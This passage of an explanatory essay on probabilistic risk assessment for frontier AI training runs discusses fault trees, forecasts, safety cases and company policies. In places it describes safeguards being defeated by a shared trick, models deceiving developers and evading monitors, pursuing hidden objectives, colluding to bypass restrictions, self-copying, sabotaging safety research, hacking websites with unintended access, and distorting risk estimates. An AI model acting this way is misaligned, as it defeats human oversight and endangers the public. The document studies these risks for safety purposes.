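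In an invented tree for a finished model, the accident is an incident with more than 50 deaths. For it to happen, a group must try to use the model in an attack (1 in 10), get dangerous help from the model, and then succeed in the attack (1 in 50). The group can get help by stealing the weights (1 in 1,000) or by getting past three safeguards: the model's training to refuse, a filter on its answers and a system that monitors accounts. Each safeguard fails 1 time in 10, so all three fail together 1 time in 1,000. The two routes add up to about 1 in 500, so the probability of the accident is 1/10 × 1/500 × 1/50, or 4 in a million.

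This result doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability smaller than 1 in 1,000. But the estimated risk is low mostly because the safeguards' failure rates are multiplied together. Suppose the company built all three safeguards around the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance that a single trick defeats them all. Each safeguard would still fail one time in ten overall, so testing them separately would not reveal the shared weakness.

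| | Independent safeguards | 1% chance of a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All three safeguards fail | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| Group gets help by either route | 1 in 500 | 1 in 85 |
| Incident with more than 50 deaths | 4 in a million | 23 in a million |

The common-cause failure makes the accident about six times more likely. The other multiplications have a similar problem, because a group skilled enough to defeat the safeguards is also more likely than most to carry out a successful attack.

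The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had several backup diesel generators, and the chance of all of them failing independently was tiny. In 2011 a tsunami flooded nearly all of them at once, and three reactor cores melted.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The first large assessment of this kind was the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. His team drew fault trees for two reactors, as well as event trees, which show what could follow an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, depending on whether each safety system works. They estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years.

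A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the method was sound but the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, which had compared the danger from reactors with the danger from meteorites.

Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and cooling water escaped. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The study was right about the main sources of risk, whether or not its estimate of the total risk was accurate.

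The total is still hard to check. Commercial power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, so a rate of 1 in 20,000 predicts about one core-melt accident. There have been three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which destroyed five cores. If the predicted rate were right, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8%. This suggests the estimate was too low for the world's reactors. However, the team had studied only two American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design.

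In half a century of operation, American reactors have had one such accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. That record is consistent with the study's estimate, but also with any rate from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, so it can't determine the risk to within a factor of ten.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA lost confidence in probabilistic risk assessment early. During the Apollo programme, a contractor calculated that the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them back was below 5%, but six of the seven attempts succeeded. When NASA built the Space Shuttle, it relied mainly on engineering judgement and qualitative reviews.

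After the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Managers said about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers said roughly 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one.

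The managers' figure conflicted with evidence available at the time. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought mature rockets might achieve a failure rate of 1 in 50, and 1 in 100 with great care, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. NASA eventually flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, a rate of about 1 in 68 flights. The engineers' rough guess was close to this rate, while the managers' figure was about 1,500 times too low.

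The managers wanted to fly on schedule, as an AI company wants to start its next run. But AI has no equivalent of those 2,900 rocket flights. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with *Challenger*, argues that this difference is one of degree, because the engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities that experts derive from qualitative judgements, since choosing to do nothing also carries risks. This is a good reason to make estimates, but it doesn't ensure that they are precise enough to use with any particular limit.

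### Building risk models for AI

Fault trees are difficult to apply to AI systems because nobody can break an AI system into parts with known failure rates. An engineer can list the generators and transformers in a power grid and look up how often each fails, but no such list exists for a neural network's weights. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adds that an AI system may develop new ways to fail that its designers never put in the tree. It compares the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

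Wisakanto and colleagues start from aspects of the system, such as its abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, rather than from its parts. An assessor traces paths from each aspect to a harm in society and also works backwards from the harm. Because there is little past data, the assessor places the likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and records the assumptions behind each choice. A band reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure, but a band from 1 to 10 in a million would include the illustrative limit, so it would not settle whether the risk is within that limit.

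The most detailed numerical models concern cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does.

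For example, 20 groups that each make 50 attempts a year, with a 2% success rate and $500,000 of damage per success, cause an expected $10 million of damage a year. If AI raises each of these four numbers by half, the total rises fivefold, to about $51 million. Errors also multiply, so if each number could be wrong by a factor of two, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16.

Murray and colleagues estimated what attackers could do without AI from past cases and reports on criminal groups. To estimate how much AI would add, they asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that attackers had an AI able to solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. Each gave up to 50 estimates with uncertainty ranges, discussed them with the group, and revised them. This took so much work that the experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small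 and medium-sized businesses. For the other scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different experts.

The team could compare simulated and human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times larger using the human experts' figures. The human experts also disagreed more with one another as the imagined AI became more capable. One apparently ignored the starting figure and gave an estimate three times lower.

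In the models, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to reduce the damage in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues think this happened partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, and partly because those experts gave ranges that were too narrow and left out the costliest attacks. The apparent reduction may therefore be due more to the method than to any real effect of AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

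These models estimate expected yearly damage in dollars, so even accurate versions would not show whether a training run stays within a limit on deaths. An average of $10 million a year could come from many small thefts or from a tiny chance of a disaster. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, extreme attacks may account for much of the expected harm and that experts find them hard to judge by intuition. The models also leave out completely new kinds of attack, improvements in defence, and safeguards that might keep attackers from using the AI.

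For biological attacks, experts have estimated the outcome more directly. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities. The study does not trace the steps from a particular model to an epidemic, so it can't show how much of this fivefold increase to assign to one training run.

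### Open problems and loss of control

Jackson and colleagues' 2026 paper on open problems, which followed a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent without good reason. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. Accounting for these links is laborious, because ten inputs form 45 pairs and an analyst would have to estimate how each pair is related from almost no data.

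A risk model also covers only the scenarios that its builders choose, so it may give a lower bound on the total risk. That is enough for comparing two safeguards, but showing that a training run stays within a limit requires an upper bound. No one can check the estimated total against past catastrophes, whereas flood modellers can check theirs against flood records.

The workshop paper recommends building several risk models with different assumptions. Similar results should increase confidence, and differences show which assumptions matter. The models might also agree on which safeguard reduces risk most even if their estimates of total risk differ widely. But agreement is weak evidence if every model relies on the same experts or the same AI-generated estimates. An AI system's estimates of AI risk may also be unreliable because a capable system might have reasons to distort its answers.

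Loss of control is harder to model than misuse. Analysts of cyberattacks have a standard catalogue of the steps attackers take, based on many real attacks, but no equivalent exists for an AI system that escapes its developer's control. The safeguards are also unlikely to fail independently. A model that could deceive its developers might pass its safety tests, mislead the staff who monitor it and hide the evidence of both failures. Deception would then be a single cause behind most of the branches in the invented tree above.

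Researchers can still study the problem in simulation. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scored 13 frontier models for loss-of-control risk, then placed them in contained scenarios. In some, the models could pursue a hidden objective while giving obedient answers. In others, they could work with other AI systems to get round a restriction. The scores correlated strongly with how often the models failed (0.84, where 1 would be perfect). Such a score may help a regulator decide which models to worry about most, but it doesn't give the probability that a model will fail in the same way outside the simulation, or that people would die if it did.

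### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly, without modeling the chain of events that leads to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of its standing panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive at its start, which would be more than 800 million deaths. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050.

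In September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) launched a set of forecasts made entirely by AI models. Each forecast is the median answer of four leading models from different families. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The definition of catastrophe is similar.

| Chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
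|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

For 2050, the four models' answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so the median of 6% hides a fivefold disagreement.

The experts' answers depend heavily on how fast they expect AI to improve. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of catastrophe by then at 0.08%. If it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figure is 1%, about 12 times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier survey in which AI test scores had already outpaced most panellists' short-term expectations. If the panel is still underestimating progress, its own conditional forecasts imply that its 0.3% estimate is too low.

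The definition of harm matters even more. If harm means an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the panel's median rises from 2% to a 62% chance by 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. The most commonly expected causes were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. Much of this risk may therefore come from how people use ordinary AI systems, and a limit on frontier training runs would not prevent that part.

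Expert surveys can give inconsistent estimates of AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years under business as usual. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be over 85%. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave no more than a one-in-four chance by 2031 to an event whose criteria were at least as easy to meet. Overlap between the risks in the first study explains part of the gap, but people may also give higher probabilities when asked about many dangers separately.

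Some researchers give much higher figures for much worse outcomes. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compares AI models' answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The question did not specify a date. The researchers' median answer was 5% and their mean was 16%, but the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

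Estimates from the 241 AI models that Kauk questioned varied much less, with a median of 10% and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. These estimates aren't independent, because the models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations. More expensive models gave somewhat higher estimates, which could mean that estimates rise with capability, but Kauk's data isn't enough to establish that.

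### How much precision forecasts offer

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI and asked them to look for the questions that divided them. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

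These forecasts disagree far too much to support a limit of a few in a million per run. If 200 runs shared the whole risk equally, each would carry a risk of 6 in a million by the sceptics' forecast and 1,000 in a million by the concerned group's. A regulator would ask for slightly better safeguards if it believed the sceptics, but would refuse nearly every run if it believed the concerned group. Both forecasts also cover AI as a whole for most of a century, and nobody knows how much of that risk comes from any one run.

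A good forecasting record is only weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small risks accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on its standard test in July 2026, which is a good reason to take automated forecasts seriously on questions like those in the test. But very small probabilities are as hard to check in forecasts as in tests. If a forecaster correctly gives 0.3% to each of 1,000 unrelated events, about three of them should happen, whereas probably none would if the right figure were 0.03%. Catastrophe forecasts can't be checked this way because no one has 1,000 comparable cases.

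### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, wants AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", which *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. The name refers to Arthur Compton's risk limit for the first atomic test, which the paper gives as 3 in 100,000, ten times the figure in Pearl Buck's article. Tegmark has put the constant at about 90%, based on research in which weaker AI systems tried to supervise stronger ones in games.

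The calculation is more than a guess because researchers can measure the supervisor's chance of winning a game. But *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* presents it as an estimate of real risk only once researchers have repeated it in more realistic settings. The result also depends on how much stronger the supervised system is and on what other precautions people take. The 90% is therefore conditional on a particular way of building and controlling superhuman AI, and is not the risk of an ordinary training run today.

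Even a small Compton constant could be dangerous, because it measures the chance of failure in a single attempt at control. If each attempt had a 1% chance of failing and people had to succeed 100 times, they would have only a 37% chance of keeping control throughout.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A fault tree gives the probability of an accident on the assumption that the tree is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied what happens when it might not be, during a debate over whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe. Then:

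P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

P(X | sound) is the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is correct, the figure a safety report gives. P(X | flawed) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument contains a serious mistake.

Suppose a developer estimates the risk of a run at 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument behind the estimate is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is sound contributes 0.99 × 1 in 10 million, or about 0.1 in a million, to the total risk. The chance that it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 1 in 1,000, or 10 in a million. The total is about 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times the developer's estimate and twice the illustrative limit. The possible flaw accounts for 99% of that total.

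If the developer refined the argument until it gave a risk of 1 in 10 billion, the total risk would fall by only about 1%. But halving the chance of a flaw in the argument would nearly halve the total.

In an extreme case from the collider debate, a physicist who had worked on the collider's safety spoke of probabilities below 10^-40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Even a one in a billion chance of a mistake in the reasoning would be 10^31 times larger than that.

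Serious mistakes are much more common than that. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal faced the same scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, where errors can be fatal, staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1% to 2% of cases. An argument for the safety of the earlier Brookhaven collider took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument failed.

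That argument was flawed because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth. If they had, nobody would be here to notice. Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of less than one in a trillion per year was still reassuring, but the physicists did not have it when they switched the collider on.

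Experts can also misapply a theory they understand. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers expected an explosion equivalent to 6 megatons of TNT, but it reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Nielsen is glad that physicists made this mistake about lithium rather than about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

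### Guessing the risk in the flawed case

One objection to the formula is that P(X | flawed) is itself a guess, and someone could get almost any answer by changing it. In the worked example, a guess of 1 in 10 would raise the total to about 1 in 1,000, while a guess of 1 in a million would lower it to about 1 in 9 million.

Ord and colleagues accept that this is the hardest term to estimate, but argue that leaving it out still involves a guess. Someone who accepts the developer's estimate of 1 in 10 million without adjustment assumes either that the argument can't be wrong or that the run would be just as safe if it were. Both assumptions are harder to defend than a rough figure. Accounting for the uncertainty could in principle lower the risk estimate, but when an argument gives an extremely low probability, nearly every alternative is higher.

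Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. In one of their examples, their method raises a risk estimate from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million. If there were a 90% chance that the method was wrong and the original estimate right, the average would still be about 1 in 10 million, 100 times the original. They answer the complaint that this reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil by pointing out that nobody knows of any way for a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems equally likely to do so. A developer can't rely on this answer, because researchers have described several ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe.

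A regulator can narrow the guess by asking how dangerous the run would seem if nobody had made a safety argument. Forecasts are a rough guide to this, although they already assume some safety work. The 1 in 1,000 used in the worked example is the concerned group's 20% divided among 200 runs. Replacing it with the sceptics' 6 in a million gives a total risk of about 1 in 6 million. The two groups' estimates of the run's risk would still differ by a factor of about 60, even with the same safety argument and the same 1% chance of a flaw.

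The developer can also reduce the risk from a flawed safety argument by adding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each independently has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the risk from the flawed case falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. Physicists defending the Large Hadron Collider similarly argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate, and that even if they didn't, the survival of dense old stars showed that they would be harmless. For an AI run, one argument might rest on the model's inability to do serious damage and another on safeguards that would stop it from trying. However, a single flaw could undermine both arguments if they depended on tests that the model could recognise.

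## Deciding whether a run may start

Deciding whether a run may start means comparing the developer's risk estimate with the regulator's limit. In the worked example, the limit is 5 in a million and the developer argues that the run's risk is 1 in 10 million, so the run passes easily. But if there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would then be 1 in 1,000, the average risk is about 10 in a million and the run fails.

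To see how sound the argument must be, let q be the chance that it is flawed. In millionths, the average risk is:

0.1 × (1 − q) + 1,000 × q

This is below 5 only if q is below about 0.49%, or roughly 1 in 200. Refining the developer's estimate barely helps, because even an estimate of zero risk would raise the highest permissible q only to 0.5%.

The permissible q depends much more on how dangerous the run would be if the argument failed.

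| Risk if the argument is flawed | Highest chance of a flaw at which the run passes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 6 in a million | 5 in 6 |

The bottom row uses the sceptical forecasters' estimate of AI risk, divided among 200 runs. A regulator who agreed with them would approve the run on a weak argument. A regulator who agreed with the concerned group, whose forecast gives 1 in 1,000, would want an argument with less than a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong. The two regulators could reach opposite decisions even if both accepted every detail of the developer's safety work.

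A developer would struggle to show that fewer than one in 200 of its arguments fail. By the rule of three, it would need about 600 similar arguments that all turned out to be sound. The record so far is short and includes at least one serious mistake. In February 2026, Anthropic rated four kinds of risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping build biological weapons had been off for eleven months, during 133 million chats with contractors. Anthropic then revised one of its February ratings for the worse, according to a cybersecurity blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

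If each of the four ratings had a 0.5% chance of resting on a serious mistake, the chance of any such mistake would have been only 2%. A mistake that changes a rating is less serious than one that raises the risk to 1 in 1,000, so this doesn't show that the true q is above 0.49%. But a company that claims a lower figure needs evidence beyond its own confidence.

### Average or upper bound

The figure of 10 in a million averages over the possibilities that the argument is sound and that it is flawed. A regulator could instead use the most likely value, or an upper bound that the risk has a 5% chance of exceeding. The table compares these rules for the worked example and for an invented run with a 90% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in a million and a 10% chance of carrying 20 in a million.

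| Risk, in millionths | Worked example | Invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | 0.1 | 1 |
| 95% upper bound | 0.1 | 20 |
| Average | 10 | 2.9 |

Using an upper bound here would allow the more dangerous run, even though an upper bound sounds cautious. The worked example has only a 1% chance of a high risk, which is too unlikely to affect a 95% bound. The same bound would rule out the invented run, even though its average risk is within the limit.

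The average suits a risk budget better than an upper bound. Adding up the runs' average risks never understates the total, even if the runs share a flaw, but adding up their upper bounds can. The American nuclear regulator also chose averages when it adopted its safety goals in 1986.

The average is weak because it can depend almost entirely on a guess about an unlikely case. In the worked example, 99% of the average comes from the assumed risk of 1 in 1,000, which nobody has measured. An upper bound from testing doesn't require that guess. A regulator could demand that a run pass both tests, but would then refuse some runs that fit within the budget, like the invented one.

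### Burden of proof and delay

Suppose experts can say only that a run's risk is between 0.1 and 1,000 in a million. The run starts if the regulator has to prove that the risk exceeds the limit, but stays on hold if the developer has to prove that it doesn't.

Companies and their critics already disagree about when a developer may leave a known risk out of its assessment. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Siméon Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, would allow this only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Stelling and colleagues report that the AI company Cohere excludes the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves because it considers the studies of that risk too immature. Under the SaferAI rule, the lack of good evidence would keep that risk in the assessment.

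The developer knows the most about the run and chose to propose it, which are good reasons to give it the burden of proof. However, tests can't prove that a risk is as low as a few in a million, so a strict burden could stop every run, including those that repeat last year's methods at a similar scale. A regulator could require less proof for these repeat runs and more when the developer expects a large jump in ability.

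A regulator can also postpone the decision, which is worth doing only if new evidence could change it. Suppose an independent review of the developer's argument would take three months and find 80% of serious flaws. If the reviewers find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 1% to about 0.2%, and the average risk falls from 10 to about 2 in a million, so the run passes. If the review would find only 30% of flaws, a clean result would leave the risk at about 7 in a million, and the run would still fail after a three-month delay. A clean result can change the decision only if the review would find more than about half of all serious flaws.

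Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. The better review lowers the risk by about 8 in a million. If the catastrophe would kill 50 people, that saves 0.0004 lives on average, and three months' use of a good medical model could easily save more. If it would kill everyone, the wait saves about 64,000 lives on average. The illustrative limit is the same in both cases because it covers any incident with more than 50 deaths. With lower limits for larger death tolls, a regulator could require the review only where extinction or near-extinction was a real possibility.

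### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. The risk estimate could still inform the decision directly, as one consideration among several. They note that most industries compare risk estimates with limits directly, but that American nuclear regulators use risk thresholds to decide which safety measures are adequate.

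This indirect route has practical advantages. The hardest estimates are made before any run is waiting for approval, so there is less pressure to shape them to allow one. Fixing the tolerated risk in advance also makes it harder for a company to see a result and then decide that it is acceptable. If researchers learn that a capability is less dangerous than they thought, they can change the capability threshold without reconsidering how much risk society will tolerate.

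Campos and colleagues describe how a developer can convert a risk tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds by modeling how harm could occur. Each pair has a threshold for a key risk indicator and one for a key control indicator. The risk indicator measures danger, usually through the AI's performance on a set of tasks, and the control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. When the AI reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must meet the matching control threshold.

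To choose the tasks, Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and revise them. The experts might identify which hacking task an AI would have to complete to add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large American company. Unlike most AI test scores, the result would then correspond to a real-world risk.

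In an invented example, the harm is a cyberattack on hospitals or a power grid that kills more than 50 people, and 20 criminal groups will try to use the model to carry one out. Experts estimate how much a model with a given score on a set of hacking tasks would add to each group's chance of success. Multiplying this increase by 20 gives the risk without safeguards, and comparing that risk with the illustrative limit gives the share of groups that the safeguards must stop.

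| Score on hacking tasks | Added chance of success per group | Risk without safeguards | Groups the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 1 in 10 million | 2 in a million | None |
| 30% to 60% | 1 in 100,000 | 200 in a million | 97.5% |
| Above 60% | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 in a million | 99.75% |

The capability thresholds are therefore 30% and 60%. A run with a forecast score of 50% may start only if the developer can show that its safeguards would stop 97.5% of groups. By the rule of three, about 120 realistic mock attacks would show this at 95% confidence if none of them got useful help. A forecast score above 60% would require about 1,200. Both are far more manageable than the 600,000 trials needed to test a risk of 5 in a million directly.

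The testing is easier only because the rest of the risk calculation relies on the experts' estimates. If each group's added chance of success is ten times higher than the experts thought, a model that scores 50% and meets the safeguard requirement carries a risk of 50 in a million, ten times the limit. The same error will affect every later run that relies on the table. The example also gives the whole limit to one kind of cyberattack, although biological weapons and loss of control would need shares of it too.

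According to Campos and colleagues, choosing any two of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard requirement determines the third. They add that developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks, so in practice the safeguards are often fixed and developers have to change the model's capability. If the best available safeguards stop only 95% of groups, for example, the risk without safeguards can't exceed 100 in a million, which allows each group an added chance of 5 in a million. The developer would then have to keep its model below the score at which experts expect a group's added chance to exceed that limit.

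A developer can do most of this work before training, including forecasting which safeguards the model will need. After training, it measures the model's actual score and searches for dangers that the risk model doesn't cover. For example, a developer might remove dangerous biology from the training data, then find that the model can learn it from long documents that a user supplies. If the safeguards don't meet the requirement, the framework calls for development to stop until they do.

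### What a safety case adds

The table above shows which safeguards a model needs, and a safety case is meant to provide the missing justification. Stelling and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. For frontier AI, they distinguish arguments that the model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were able, and that the model is unlikely to attempt such harm.

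Some of these arguments are more useful than others before a run. An argument from inability depends on a forecast of the model's abilities, and it will probably fail for the runs that matter most. The developer can test many of its safeguards on existing models, though a more capable model may defeat them. The developer has the least evidence for arguing that the model won't attempt harm, because training may change the model's behaviour in ways that no earlier model showed.

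In a safety case, the developer must write down each claim and what it depends on, so a reviewer can challenge the weakest one. This also shows how quickly small doubts add up. If a case depends on three claims, and each independently has a 0.2% chance of being seriously wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 0.6%. The average risk in the worked example is then about 6 in a million, which exceeds the limit. For the run to pass, each claim would need a chance of error below about 0.16%.

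The structure of a safety case doesn't make up for missing evidence. A developer can write a tidy case around a test that its model can recognise as a test. A company that writes its own case will also tend to look for evidence that the run is safe, so someone else should have the job of arguing that it isn't.

### What company policies contain

Stelling and colleagues based their assessment of twelve company policies on the SaferAI framework. They scored each policy on 65 criteria, from 0% if it didn't mention the practice to 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than statements about what a company "may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

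Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The table lists five of the companies and their scores for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting a tolerance and deriving thresholds from it.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
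| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% |
| Best practice on every criterion combined | 54% | 39% |

Meta scored 22% on setting a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Meta scored highest because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk. Google DeepMind's policy states that its thresholds for misaligned models are exploratory and have no explicit criteria for acceptable risk.

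The policies were also weak on the other steps in turning a risk tolerance into safeguards. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users get past them. None showed that its combinations of capability thresholds and safeguards would keep risk below a stated tolerance. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored as high as 50% for committing to halt development if safeguards fell short, and xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

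These scores measure what companies promise in writing. A company with good private practices but a vague policy would score badly, while another could score well even if its thresholds were too high to catch anything. SaferAI, which contributed to the benchmark, also helped the Emirati company G42 write its policy, which came third with 24%. Other graders have ranked the companies differently. The watchdog AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind.

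Some scores are also out of date. Anthropic's is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, which the company replaced with version 3 in February 2026. xAI has also issued a new policy. Revisions can change what a policy requires. An earlier xAI draft contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released that July, had already exceeded the draft thresholds for cyberattacks.

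### How Anthropic reached "low"

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is one of the most detailed published attempts to judge whether an AI company's models are safe enough. Its section on misaligned models begins much like a probabilistic risk assessment. Mowshowitz explains that it divides misalignment into known problems, unknown problems that affect much of a model's behaviour, and unknown problems that appear only in particular circumstances. For each kind, the risk is the probability that the problem exists, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and by the share of that harm that nobody prevents.

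Anthropic argues for eight claims in words instead of putting numbers into this formula. It thinks its models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, and that widespread unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, the company thinks it "somewhat likely" that something would prevent catastrophic harm. Anthropic concludes that these claims by themselves would support a rating of "very low" rather than the "low" it settled on.

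A reader who accepts everything Anthropic wrote still can't tell whether its models would meet a limit of 5 in a million, because that depends on what probabilities its words stand for. Suppose "very unlikely" means anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, and "somewhat likely" prevention leaves a 30% to 50% chance that the harm goes ahead. To stay within the limit, the chance that widespread misalignment would lead to an attempted catastrophe would have to be below 1 in 60 on the most favourable reading and below 1 in 5,000 on the least favourable.

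The claims also depend on one another. Anthropic acknowledges that if its models did have strong covert abilities, many of the other claims would fail too. An error in the first claim could therefore cause the whole argument to fail.

Mowshowitz agrees with several of the claims and with the "low" rating, but he disagrees that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. The report covers eight, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. He argues that ruling out these eight is weak evidence about dangers the company didn't think of. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem. In one set of tests, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, but the company found out only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

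Outside reviewers had limited means to check this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing.

### A threshold at a factor of two

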